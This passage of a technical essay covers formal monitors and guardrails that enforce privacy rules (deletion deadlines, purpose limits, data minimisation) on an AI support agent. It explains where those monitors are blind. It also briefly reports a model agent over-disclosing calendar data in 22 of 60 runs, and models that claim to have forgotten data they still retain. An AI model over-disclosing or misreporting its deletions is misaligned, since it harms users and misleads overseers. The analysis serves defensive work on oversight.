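where each term is a worst case. The system time covers reporting events and carrying out the monitor's commands. The communication time counts twice because a message has to go each way. If the shop's software needs 200 milliseconds, a message 50 and the monitor 100, the total is 200 + 2 × 50 + 100 = 400 milliseconds. A clock that ticks every second is then slow enough, but one that ticks every 300 milliseconds is too fast.

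With daily ticks, the shop has plenty of time unless the deletion is slow. If clearing a record from the database can take 36 hours, a command issued at the end of the last day comes too late. The shop could have the monitor enforce a limit of 28 days, which would leave two days for the deletion.

A stricter limit also leaves time for repairs. With a 25-day limit, the monitor would change a compliant run only if the agent would have deleted the record more than 25 days after the request. This seems better for the shop than either extreme, because few customers or agents would need the last five days.

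### Ensuring E with a stricter rule

Schneider proved that monitors that can only halt a system enforce only safety properties, but a monitor that can delete records can also make E hold. D is a safety property, so enforcing it is consistent with the theorem. The monitor can delete the records before the clock tick that would complete a violation of D.

E is a liveness property, and the monitor makes it hold by enforcing a safety property that implies it:

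```
ALWAYS (FORALL user. collects(user) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,b] deletes(user))
```

Any finite *b* works, as Hublet and colleagues observe for a similar rule in their GDPR case study. If *b* is 365 days, the monitor deletes every record within a year after the agent collects it. Every resulting trace satisfies E, so the monitor is sound for E.

The monitor is not transparent for E. An agent that deletes a record on day 400 complies with E, but the monitor deletes the record on day 365, perhaps while the customer is still placing orders. With a larger *b* the monitor changes fewer runs, but for every *b* some compliant run deletes the record later than *b* allows. The shop could instead count the days from a customer's last order, which would spare active customers. But the new rule would no longer imply E, because it would never require deleting the record of a customer who kept ordering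 forever.

A more sophisticated monitor could not avoid the problem. The 2024 paper proves that only safety properties can have a monitor that is both sound and transparent, for the same reason as with gates.

A halting monitor can also make E hold by enforcing a stricter safety property, such as "never collect any record". Being able to delete records lets a monitor enforce a stricter rule that still allows the shop to do business.

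The two papers define "enforceable" differently. Under the 2022 definition, a requirement is enforceable only if a monitor can accept exactly the traces that comply. E fails this test but meets the 2024 definition, which requires only that a sound monitor exist. This is a weak requirement, because a monitor that deletes each record the moment the agent collects it is also sound for E, but would leave the agent with no records to work from. A reader told that a tool enforces eventual deletion therefore still needs to know which compliant runs the tool changes.

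The same thing happens with rules that offer a choice. Suppose the shop must either notify Alice now or eventually delete her record. WhyEnf cannot determine whether the agent will delete the record later, so it enforces a stricter rule than the shop wrote and sends the notice immediately unless the agent deletes the record in the same step.

### What the monitor needs, and what happens when deletion fails

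To delete Alice's record on day 34, the monitor needs more than the power to intercept calls:

- It needs its own credentials for the database. If it used the agent's, it would lose access whenever someone locked the agent out for misbehaving.
- It needs a reliable clock that the agent cannot change.
- It has to be running when the deadline arrives, and its list of duties has to survive a restart. Otherwise, a crash on day 20 could erase every trace of Alice's request.
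- It needs a deletion tool that works.

These powers also make the monitor more dangerous. If a gate wrongly blocks a harmless call, the agent can usually try again, but a monitor that acts on a forged `request_deletion(Alice)` may destroy the record of a customer who wanted to keep her account. The shop should therefore accept deletion requests only from a source that has checked the requester's identity.

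WhyEnf's guarantee assumes that the system carries out every command. In the example, WhyEnf removes the duty from its list as soon as it has issued the deletion command on day 40. If the database then returns an error, the record is still there when day 41 begins, and D is broken. The software that carries out the commands has to notice the error and try again. (Even a successful call may leave copies elsewhere.)

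One way to represent this is to split the deletion into two events, an attempt that the monitor can cause and a confirmation from the database that it can only observe. The monitor therefore cannot enforce "the database confirms the deletion within 30 days", but it can enforce "from day 25 after the request, attempt the deletion every day until the database confirms it". This requirement is weaker, but the monitor can meet it even while the database is down.

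Repeated attempts help most if failures are independent. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of failing, six daily attempts from day 25 to day 30 would all fail only once in a million cases. But an outage that lasts all week would make every attempt fail. The monitor should also alert staff after the first failure, while they still have time to delete the record by hand.

### How fast the tools are, and how correct

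Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on a real system's log of 5,630 events recorded over 515 days. They had no access to the system, so they replayed the log at higher and higher speeds. WhyEnf kept up while enforcing all six GDPR rules, even when each day of the log was replayed in about a fifth of a second, and its longest delay was 96 milliseconds. For the 30-day deletion rule alone, the longest delay was 19 milliseconds at an average of about 600 events per second, which is far more than the number of calls a support agent makes.

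The log contains only eight deletion requests, so it is weak evidence of how WhyEnf would perform for a shop with thousands of pending deletions. In a more informative test on artificial traces, with 256 random events in every step, WhyEnf averaged about 1 millisecond per step for the deletion rule. None of these measurements include the time to send a command over a network or to carry it out.

In 2025, the group published a faster tool called EnfGuard, which accepts more kinds of rules. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, compared it with the two earlier tools on 39 policies, including privacy rules, rules for a distributed computing platform and fraud detection:

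| Tool | When it acts | Policies supported |
|---|---|---|
| EnfPoly | When an event arrives | 7 |
| WhyEnf | Also before clock ticks | 17 |
| EnfGuard | Also before clock ticks | 39 |

EnfGuard adds counts, averages and functions that users write in Python. Functions allow rules such as "after notice number *n*, send notice number *n* + 1", under which a single notice would oblige the monitor to send infinitely many. EnfGuard's check therefore restricts how functions may supply the details of events that the monitor causes.

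On a large formula that combines the GDPR rules, EnfGuard handled 810 events per second and WhyEnf handled 25. EnfGuard slowed to between 20 and 200 events per second on policies with frequent calculations or commands, and it could not keep up with real time on one policy. The comparison also showed that WhyEnf enforced two policies incorrectly. WhyEnf's algorithm has been proved sound, but the proof does not cover errors in the program that implements it.

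These tools only decide what should happen, so other software has to intercept the agent's actions and carry out the commands. Basin and colleagues describe InstrLib, a library that connects Python programs to EnfGuard, and report at most 10 to 15 milliseconds of added delay in the group's earlier tests on web applications. A similar connection for AI agents would be useful, because their monitors may lack a good way to express deadlines. The rule language in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, for instance, has no built-in notion of time, and the paper leaves duties with time limits to future work.

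### Proving in advance that duties can be met

Instead of relying on a monitor, the shop could try to prove before deployment that its system will meet its duties. *Towards Practical Privacy Policy Enforcement* argues for such static verification, partly because privacy policies contain liveness requirements that monitoring handles poorly. Another reason it gives is that users need to know why the system refuses to share someone's data, because the solution may be to ask that person for consent.

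A policy can also create duties that it forbids anyone to fulfil. Suppose the shop adds a rule against deleting any record within 60 days of a purchase. If a customer asks for deletion the day after buying something, the record must be deleted, but nobody is allowed to delete it in time. *Formally Ensuring the Permissibility of Obligations in Security and Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, 2013) defines the *Δ-property*, which a policy has if it always permits people to meet the duties they incur. Under such a policy, nobody misses a duty because the policy forbade the required action.

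No algorithm can decide for every policy whether it has the Δ-property. Chowdhury developed a partly automated method that works under certain restrictions and used it to show that one formal reading of the privacy rule in HIPAA, the US health information law, has the property. WhyEnf's check addresses a related problem by rejecting any policy that would require the monitor to cause deletions for one rule and block them for another.

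The Δ-property guarantees only that someone can delete the record in time. Proving that the support agent will delete it would require analysing the behaviour of its language model, which is far harder than analysing ordinary code. The shop could instead verify a short, fixed program that looks for overdue requests every night and deletes the records. The program would still need a working database.

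### Shields that guarantee liveness

In machine learning, a *shield* is a monitor that overrides a learned controller's actions when necessary. Most shields enforce only safety properties. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that also enforce liveness properties, and tests them on a simulated robot that must keep returning to certain places while collecting rewards.

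Their method assumes that the controller assigns a probability to each available action. The shield counts how often the controller has had the chance to take a required action and has not taken it. It then raises the weight of that action in proportion:

```
new weight  =  original probability + γ × missed chances
```

The number γ sets how strongly the shield intervenes. After adding this amount, the shield rescales the weights so they sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold, and rescales again.

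Suppose a controller for the shop can only delete a record or wait, and chooses to delete 20% of the time. With γ = 0.2 and a threshold of 10%, the probability of deletion rises to 60% after 5 missed chances and 80% after 15. After 35, the probability of waiting falls to the 10% threshold, so the shield removes that option and the controller has to delete. With γ = 1, this happens after 7 missed chances.

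The shield is not transparent either, because it changes the behaviour of a controller that would have deleted the record at its 36th chance. Anand and colleagues prove that, for runs of any fixed length, one can choose γ and the threshold so that the shield reduces the probability of any run that could still comply by as little as one likes. Reducing this interference means a longer wait for the required action.

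The guarantee holds only if the system's states and the possible results of each action are known, and the run starts in a state from which the goal is achievable. A shield that models the results as an opponent's choices guarantees success in every run, but only where no sequence of bad results could prevent it, while one that models them as random guarantees success with probability 1.

This difference matters for the deletion tool. If every attempt may fail, an opponent could make them all fail, so no shield could guarantee deletion. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, a shield that keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability 1. That would satisfy E but not D, because success might come after day 30. The method can also adapt when an action becomes temporarily or permanently unavailable. But if the only deletion tool is permanently unavailable, deletion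 becomes impossible and the guarantee no longer holds.

A support agent does not fit these assumptions well. It produces text instead of choosing from a short list with known probabilities, and nobody has a complete map of the states it can reach. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, which conducts this research, is extending its work to tool-using agents. The institute's page *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems* describes recent methods for such agents, which translate written procedure manuals into formal checks and models. Developers can use these to test and debug an agent, but the page does not describe a shield that makes the agent complete its duties.

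## Purpose limits and data minimisation

Being able to delete records lets a monitor enforce D, but does not help it enforce G, which allows disclosures to depend only on what the stated purpose authorises. No single run can violate G, so finding a violation requires comparing what the agent disclosed in different situations.

### Two runs that look harmless

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, use the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. It may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. With times filled in, two of its runs might look like this:

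| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | Find a time for a team meeting |
| Free slots | 10:00 and 11:00 | 10:00 and 11:00 |
| Why 9:00 is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10:00 | 11:00 |

Both offers are for free slots, and neither mentions the interview, so nothing is wrong with either run by itself. But the request and the free slots are the same in both runs, so unless the assistant chooses at random, only the reason for the 9:00 appointment, which the assistant was not allowed to use, can explain the different offers. A colleague who knew this pattern could infer from an offer of 11:00 that the user had an interview.

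Likewise, for the shop's parcels, a run with an illness and an "urgent" label violates G only when paired with a run that has neither.

### Policies on sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) represents a system by the set of all traces it can produce. A *hyperproperty* is a set of such sets, which represent the systems that a policy allows. One example is "the mean response time over all runs is at most one second". Under this policy, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are. Schneider's "single runs" premise excludes such policies.

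The best-known hyperproperty is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that commands from users with high security clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. G is more permissive because the purpose allows some private information, such as the free slots, to affect what others see.

Safety properties have a counterpart here. In an ordinary safety property, a single finite trace is enough to prove a violation. In a *k-safety* hyperproperty, a set of at most *k* finite traces is enough. Write *M* ≤ *T* if every trace in *M* is the beginning of some trace in *T*. Then *H* is *k*-safety if

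```
∀T ( T ∉ H  ⇒  ∃M ( M ≤ T,  M has at most k finite traces,
                     and  ∀T' ( M ≤ T'  ⇒  T' ∉ H ) ) )
```

With *k* = 1, this is ordinary safety. Clarkson and Schneider give an example for larger *k*: a system splits a secret into *k* shares and must never output all of them, counting all its runs together. If each run outputs one share, proving a violation takes *k* runs.

### Why a monitor that sees one run cannot detect the violation

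Pandey and colleagues state the purpose condition formally. In slightly simplified notation, it is

```
For all runs s and t that the agent can produce:
   task(s) = task(t)  and  D(context(s)) = D(context(t))
      ⇒  α(disclosed(s)) = α(disclosed(t))
```

`context` is the sensitive information the agent may read, and `D` selects the part the purpose authorises, such as the free slots. The function `α` keeps only the parts of a disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient. The condition is a 2-safety property, because two conflicting runs prove a violation and no further run can remove the conflict.

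The paper's central theorem is that a monitor which examines one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects no violation of this condition. The proof is short:

1. Take any trace *t* and compare it with itself. The disclosures are the same, so the condition holds.
2. An agent that could produce only *t* would therefore comply.
3. Flagging *t* would be a false alarm for that agent.
4. This is true of every trace, so the monitor can never flag anything.

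For example, an assistant that offers 11:00 whenever that slot is free, whatever else is in the calendar, would also produce run 2. No monitor, however capable, can determine from run 2 alone which assistant produced it, whatever the choice of `D` and `α`.

Under the theorem's definition, any alarm based on a single run is a false alarm, because one run cannot violate the condition. Suppose the assistant writes in its notes that it avoided 10:00 because of the interview. Most reviewers would find this suspicious, but flagging it would still count as a false alarm. A monitor can use such evidence if its operators accept that some alarms will be wrong.

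### Nine judges and six guardrails

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of pairs of runs like the one above, using ten scenarios with three repetitions of each. Each model first judged the actions one at a time, then saw both runs together.

| What the model judged | Result over 30 trials per model |
|---|---|
| Single actions from a violating pair | Eight models never blocked any; Kimi-K2.6 did in 3 trials |
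| Single actions from a harmless pair | Seven models never blocked any; DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 2 trials and Kimi-K2.6 in 1 |
| An openly forbidden forwarding of data | All nine models blocked it in all 30 trials |
| Both runs of a violating pair together | Eight models flagged it in all 30 trials; Llama-4-Maverick did in 17 |

The three trials in which Kimi-K2.6 blocked something are weak evidence of detection, because it also blocked a harmless action. The models did much better once they could compare the runs, but the paper does not report how often they flag two harmless runs shown together, so their false-alarm rate in that setting is unknown. The researchers also chose runs that differed only in the hidden reason and the resulting offer. A deployed monitor would have to find or create such a pair itself.

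The paper also surveys six guardrails for agents. It defines eight classes of violation, including acting outside the task, using data from forbidden sources and disclosing more than the user consented to. It then works out how many classes each design could cover:

| Guardrail | What it observes | Classes covered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each call | The current action | 0 |
| Task Shield | The action and the user's task | 1 |
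| RTBAS | Where data came from | 3 |
| CaMeL | Data flow, control flow and permissions | 5 |
| Fides | Labels for secrecy and trust | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 |

None of the six guardrails compares one run with another, so they all miss violations like the one in the scheduling example. The researchers rated the guardrails from their published designs without running them, and gave each the most generous plausible rating, so the software might do worse on the other classes.

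Some violations build up over several steps that each look harmless, but are still visible within a single run. In another of the paper's tests, a Qwen3-30B agent gradually disclosed more of a calendar than its user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that tracked the total disclosed so far, it happened in none, and the guard didn't block any of the harmless control runs.

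### Agents that behave randomly

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ by chance. An assistant that tosses a coin to decide whether to offer 10:00 or 11:00 violates the formal condition, even though its offers reveal nothing about the interview.

Clarkson and Schneider describe an older way to allow for randomness, *generalized noninterference*. For any two runs of a system, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other. No finite set of runs can prove a violation, because the missing run may not have been observed yet, so this policy is not *k*-safety for any *k*. It can also be too weak, because it depends only on which outputs are possible and not on how likely they are. In one of their examples, a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret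 is, but if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times in three.

For language models, Pandey and colleagues therefore require that, given the task and the authorised information, the disclosure be statistically independent of everything else in the context. They prove that a monitor cannot determine from one run whether an agent meets this condition, because an agent that leaks and one that does not can both produce the same run. Comparing many runs helps, but no finite number gives certainty, because a leak can be arbitrarily small.

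An auditor needs more runs to detect a smaller leak. Suppose the assistant offers 10:00 50% of the time when the hidden appointment is an ordinary meeting, and 20% of the time when it is an interview. About 40 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rate for interviews were 49% instead of 20%, the auditor would need about 40,000 runs of each kind.

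Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this way, with 80 runs of the scheduling task, and found no leak. Their first analysis had wrongly indicated one because a program counted a particular word in the messages, and the wording happened to differ between conditions. The assistant had offered the same slots in both. `α` is supposed to discard such differences in wording, and choosing it well takes human judgement.

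### Following the data with tags

One reply to the theorem is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check in a single run. *Taint tracking* does this by attaching tags to data. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, describe such a system for web applications:

1. The system gives each piece of data that a user enters its own tag.
2. As the application runs, every value it computes receives the tags of all the inputs that influenced it.
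3. The application labels each output with a purpose, such as marketing. Before the output leaves, the monitor looks up its tags and blocks it if any of those inputs may not be used for that purpose.

"No value with a medical tag reaches the courier" is a safety property, so a gate that can read the tags can enforce it. But enforcing it also blocks some harmless outputs. Suppose a program joins Alice's address and her medical note into one text, then removes the note. The remaining text may keep the medical tag, in which case the monitor would block an address label that contains only the address. Pandey and colleagues expect taint tracking to cause some false positives of this kind, but do not measure how many.

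Tracking can also miss violations of G. In the scheduling example, the assistant uses the reason only to choose between two slots, both of which it may disclose, and does not copy the word "interview" into its message. This is an *implicit flow*, and a tracker that follows only copied or computed values does not detect it. According to Pandey and colleagues, the designers of Fides acknowledge that it does not prevent implicit flows.

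A stricter tracker could tag every choice the agent makes after reading restricted data. Developers using Hublet and colleagues' system write applications in a special programming language whose rules pass the tags along. A language model has no such rules, and anything in its input might affect any word of its output. A cautious tracker would therefore have to give everything the model writes the tags of everything it has read. Once the support agent had read Alice's full record, it could no longer send even her address to the courier. Pandey and colleagues likewise expect that tracking implicit flows would block nearly every disclosure made after an agent reads unauthorised information.

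### Comparing runs

Clarkson and Schneider prove that any *k*-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. Two copies are enough for G. A monitor could run the assistant once with the real calendar and once with the interview replaced by an ordinary meeting, and hold back the offer until both copies have chosen a slot. If the slots differ, the pair of runs contains a bad prefix.

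Running a second copy of the assistant at least doubles the computation required. The second copy also needs simulated tools so that it doesn't send real emails. If the two offers match, another alternative reason might still have changed the offer, because the monitor tested only one. If the assistant behaves randomly, a single difference between the offers is weak evidence.

A monitor could instead compare runs that occur anyway. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) presents methods for a fixed number of runs in parallel, and for runs that arrive one after another, with or without a limit on their number. Without a limit, the monitor may have to remember more and more runs, so much of the paper is about reducing memory use. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) finds that whether a monitor reading transcripts could have detected a failure depends partly on how often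 it can replay the agent, rather than on how capable it is.

Preventing violations may be easier than detecting them. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each disclosure from the authorised information alone. A separate model call could choose a slot given only the free slots, or write the label given only Alice's address. The interview or illness then cannot influence the result. This approach requires an extra call and loses any benefit the withheld information would have brought, such as faster delivery to someone who is ill.

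The assistant's owner could also remove the assistant's choice of slot by setting a rule such as "offer the earliest free slot". A gate can then check each offer against the calendar in a single run. Any two compliant runs with the same free slots contain the same offer, so the purpose condition holds. This works for scheduling, but many tasks are too open-ended for a rule that fixes every disclosure.

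### Purpose as a plan

In G, a purpose limits which information may affect a disclosure. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, instead define purpose through planning. An action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan that achieves the purpose as well as possible, without redundant steps.

In their example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice that the physician also owns. The hospital allows physicians to send records only for treatment, but the physician may have sent this one for profit. An auditor models the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of their results and a reward for each action. The X-ray is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9, and otherwise the physician needs the practice's test.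 A diagnosis has a reward of 12, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a factor γ below 1.

If the X-ray was enough, diagnosing at once is worth 12γ, while sending the record first is worth 12γ². With γ = 0.9, the values are 10.8 and 9.72. Someone who cared only about treatment would not have sent the record, so the auditor can conclude that the physician broke the rule.

If the X-ray was not enough, sending the record was the best plan for both treatment and profit. The log is the same either way, so the auditor cannot tell which purpose the physician had. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule that allows only certain purposes.

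This method can find some violations from a single run, which is never possible with the purpose condition. This is possible because the model of the hospital specifies what someone with the right purpose would have done, but someone has to build such a model for each setting. The method would also miss the scheduling violation, since 10:00 and 11:00 serve the purpose of finding a meeting time equally well.

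Tschantz and colleagues found in a survey that people's use of the word "purpose" matched the planning definition much better than an earlier one, under which an action is for a purpose if it helps achieve that purpose. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, extends the planning approach from actions to the use of information. Pandey and colleagues consider planning and information flow complementary, and say that nobody has yet reconciled the two.

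### Collecting only what is necessary

The GDPR requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing. This principle, *data minimisation*, featured in about 10% of the violations on a public list of GDPR cases in May 2023, according to Hublet and colleagues. They call it "inherently unmonitorable" and leave it out of their enforcement system.

They base this on the work of Arfelt and colleagues, who tried to express the principle in MFOTL:

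```
ALWAYS (collects(user, item) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY uses(user, item))
```

This is a liveness property, because the use could always come later. It is probably also too strong, because airlines can reasonably ask passengers for an emergency contact even though they almost never need it. Adding a deadline would give the formula bad prefixes, but it would make the rule even stricter about data kept for emergencies.

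The formula also misses some excess data. An agent might use a customer's date of birth in a calculation that would have given the same result without it. Whether data is necessary depends on what would have happened without it, which a single run does not show.

Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Data Minimisation*, check a restricted version by comparing runs. They consider deterministic programs that turn one input into one output, and take the output to represent the purpose. Such a program is *minimal* if different inputs always give different outputs. Their example decides whether an employee receives a benefit:

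```
input(salary)
benefits := (salary < 10000)
output(benefits)
```

The monitor stores each salary with its result. After 5,000 gives "yes" and 11,000 gives "no", it cannot conclude anything. When 6,500 also gives "yes", it reports a violation, because the program did not need to distinguish 5,000 from 6,500. Employees could instead submit a standard figure, such as 5,000 if they qualify and 15,000 if they do not.

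The method works because each run of the program is independent of the others. Pinisetty and colleagues can therefore treat repeated runs as one long trace, in which minimality is a safety property. The monitor may still miss a violation if the inputs that would reveal it never occur. It can confirm that a program is minimal only if there are finitely many possible inputs and someone tests all of them.

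The definition also depends heavily on what counts as output. If the shop's software reported only "parcel sent", its output would be the same for customers with different addresses, so it would appear not to need addresses. The output therefore has to include where the parcel went.

When data comes from several independent sources, one pair of runs is no longer enough to show that a program collects too much. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an auction that outputs the highest bid. If Bob bids 10, the result is the same whether Alice bids 5 or 6. But if Bob bids 3, the result changes, so the auction needs Alice's exact bid. A program therefore collects too much only if two different values from one source give the same output for *every* combination of the other inputs.

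Stucki and colleagues prove that, if infinitely many inputs are possible, no monitor can establish either a violation or compliance from the runs alone. A difference in input that has not affected the output in any run so far might still affect it in a later one. They therefore let the monitor analyse the program as well. For a program that takes two numbers and always returns the first, the analysis can prove that the second never matters. No analysis can settle the question for every program, so the monitor sometimes has to return "unknown".

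A support agent is much harder to analyse than these short programs, and its outputs can vary even when its inputs do not. A gate can enforce a list of the fields each task needs, as the interceptor of Kahani and colleagues does when it removes unnecessary fields from a tool call. The shop might allow the courier task to use only a name and a street address. The gate can then block or redact any call that includes a date of birth, but it cannot determine whether the courier needs the name.

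## When logged events do not match the facts

A monitor enforces requirement D by making sure that a `delete_record` event appears in the trace in time. Alice wants her data gone from the shop, and the event doesn't guarantee that. Similarly, for F, the trace can contain a notice that she never saw. For A, a classifier decides whether an email contains personal data, and the classifier can be wrong.

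### One deletion, many copies

The agent's `delete_record` tool erases one record from the shop's database, but by then Alice's data is usually in other places too. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) divides the places where an agent handles data into databases, files, search indexes, outside tools, the agent's memory and messages between agents.

Suppose the shop has given its agent a long-term memory. In a typical design, a model reads each chat and writes down facts and summaries. The system stores each of these with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that allows search by meaning, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later chats. Alice's data might then be in all of these places:

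| Copy of Alice's data | Effect of `delete_record(Alice)` | What would remove the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Record in the database | Deletes it | The call itself |
| Unused space in the database file | May leave the old text there | Overwriting the space |
| The agent's current context | None | Ending the chat |
| Facts and summaries in memory | None | Deleting or rewriting each one |
| Search index | None | Removing the embeddings and rebuilding the index |
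| Logs of tool calls | None | Redacting the arguments |
| Backups | None | Waiting until they expire, or destroying their encryption key |
| The courier's records | None | Deletion by the courier |

The context is the text the model is currently working from. If Alice's address is still in it, the agent can email the address to someone without calling `read_record` again. A gate could stop this only by recognising the address in the email.

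A memory system's own delete function may not remove everything either. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deleting a memory from forgetting it, where forgetting makes the memory less likely to be retrieved but leaves some form of it in storage. It also notes that a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the system has removed the conversation that supported it.

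### How much survives a deletion

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, as well as models that kept the whole conversation in their context, on 135 requests to forget something across 50 synthetic dialogues. A system passed a request if it had stored the information, stopped revealing it even under indirect questioning, kept unrelated memories and could still learn similar facts. The standard was strict, since one wrong answer failed the whole request. No system passed on more than 1.5% of requests, and most passed on none. On direct questions alone, the systems had forgotten the information in 7% to 54% of cases, depending on the system and the model.

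Most of the requests never reached the memory store. The simplest system, for example, saved "please forget my address" as another message. Other systems deleted too much, including a street address that nobody had asked them to forget.

If the same thing happened at the shop, D would hold. A customer who asks for deletion in a chat creates no `request_deletion` event unless some software recognises the request, and without that event no deadline applies. Accepting requests only through a verified form protects against forged ones, but the agent then has to direct customers to the form.

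An agent's claim that it deleted information is poor evidence that it did. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that current models fail to delete information even when they claim to have forgotten it. Removing only the messages that match the deletion request is not enough, because later messages depend on them.

Summaries are a large part of the problem because they can retain deleted data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes in 50 chat histories and then deleted the original text. The codes were still recoverable from the summaries in about 20% of cases, the same share as without deletion. Rewriting the summaries, dropping them or blacking out the codes each reduced recovery to zero. However, the test checked only for exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

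Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a model write memories from them. They then deleted the messages with the secrets and searched everything that someone with all the files and current keys could read:

| Method of deletion | Secrets that left a trace, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Delete the message from the database and mark its embedding as deleted | 70 |
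| Encrypt each item separately and destroy the message's key | 67 |
| Also make everything the model wrote after seeing the message unreadable | 0 |

A trace could be as little as a mention of the topic, but for 60 of the secrets the model had written a memory containing the exact text.

They also tried mem0, a widely used memory layer, on six messages. They searched for memories about the topics to be forgotten and deleted every match. Afterwards no active memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files. One reason is that mem0's delete operation copies the memory's text into a history table.

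### What a deletion event could cover

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes deletion as a cascade through logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and shared memories. To follow the cascade, a system has to track which items came from which, but summarising often destroys that information.

The third method in the table doesn't require finding the copies. Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory. Destroying one message's key makes all its descendants unreadable, including those in backups.

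This is the cautious kind of tracking that would block nearly every disclosure if a gate used it for requirement G. For deletion the cost is more bearable, but the method still erases many memories that have nothing to do with the deleted message. If a memory depends on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

```
(1 − p)^f
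```

With *p* = 1%, a memory that depends on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that depends on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read older summaries, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The system can also have the model rewrite the lost memories from the messages that remain. This restored the quality of its answers and took about 19 minutes of computing for 169 sessions.

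No storage method can erase information that is in the model's weights, that another message repeats, or that left the system before the deletion request. The courier's copy of Alice's address, for example, had already left the system. The monitor can trigger a message asking the courier to delete that copy, but it can observe only the reply.

For web applications, Hublet and colleagues define the deletion event more carefully than the shop does. Their function finds every table, row and field that carries the data's tag, deletes each one or resets it to a default, and only then records the event. Values computed from tagged data inherit its tag, so the event also covers data that the application derived from the original. But the function works on the application's database, so it would not reach a model's context or the backups.

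The shop could replace its single deletion event with one for each store:

```
requests_deletion(user) IMPLIES
     EVENTUALLY[0,30] deleted(user, database)
 AND EVENTUALLY[0,30] deleted(user, memory)
 AND EVENTUALLY[0,30] deleted(user, backups)
```

Only the software that runs each data store should record that store's deletion event, after checking that the data is gone. Writing the rule this way also exposes conflicts. For example, if backups expire after 90 days and the shop cannot edit them, it cannot satisfy the rule's last line unless it encrypts each customer's data with a separate key that it can destroy.

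### The monitor's own records

To show that it met D, the shop has to keep a record that Alice asked for deletion on day 4 and that the deletion happened by day 34. If it erased every mention of her, an auditor could not tell whether the shop had fulfilled her request or had ignored it and removed it from the log.

Some designs make this conflict worse. Ding and colleagues describe audit logs that only allow additions, so that nobody can alter the history. Fulfilling a request for erasure would break that rule.

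The log can at least leave out the data itself. In Hublet and colleagues' system, events refer to each piece of data by its tag, so the log shows that Alice asked for a particular item to be deleted, and when, but not what the item was. Logs of tool calls are riskier because the arguments often contain the data. Kahani and colleagues' audit trace includes blocked calls, so a similar trace at the shop could store an address that a gate had kept out of an email. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests redacting fields, keeping logs for a shorter time, storing references to data held elsewhere, or not collecting certain data.

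The shop also needs the log for its own operations. If it restores an old backup, Alice's record comes back, and someone has to know that she asked for its deletion before they can delete it again.

Removing Alice from the monitor's memory can even weaken another rule. The automaton for C keeps a set of customers who have revoked consent and allows any use of data about anyone else. If the shop took Alice out of the set and then restored her record from a backup, the agent could read it. The MFOTL formula that combines B and C is safer here because it requires a recorded consent, so a monitor for that formula with no information about Alice would refuse the read.

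Suppose a customer asks a shop to delete her data. A log entry with her name and the date of her request is still data about her, so the shop has to decide when to delete that too. Once it deletes the entry, it can no longer prove that it met her request.

### Sent, delivered and understood

The `notify_user` tool puts a notice in the customer's account. Alice may not log in for a month, or she may open the notice and not realise that "our logistics partner" means a company that now has her address. The single event in the trace could stand for three different facts:

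| Fact | Evidence | Monitor's power |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sent the notice | The tool call succeeded | Can cause it |
| The notice reached Alice | A receipt, or a record that she opened it | Can only observe it |
| Alice understood it | None that is reliable | Can neither cause nor observe it |

Hublet and colleagues' GDPR system works at the first level. When the application erases data, the monitor calls a function that notifies each company the application has shared that data with. The monitor can enforce this rule because it can cause the call, but the call does not ensure that anyone at the company reads the message.

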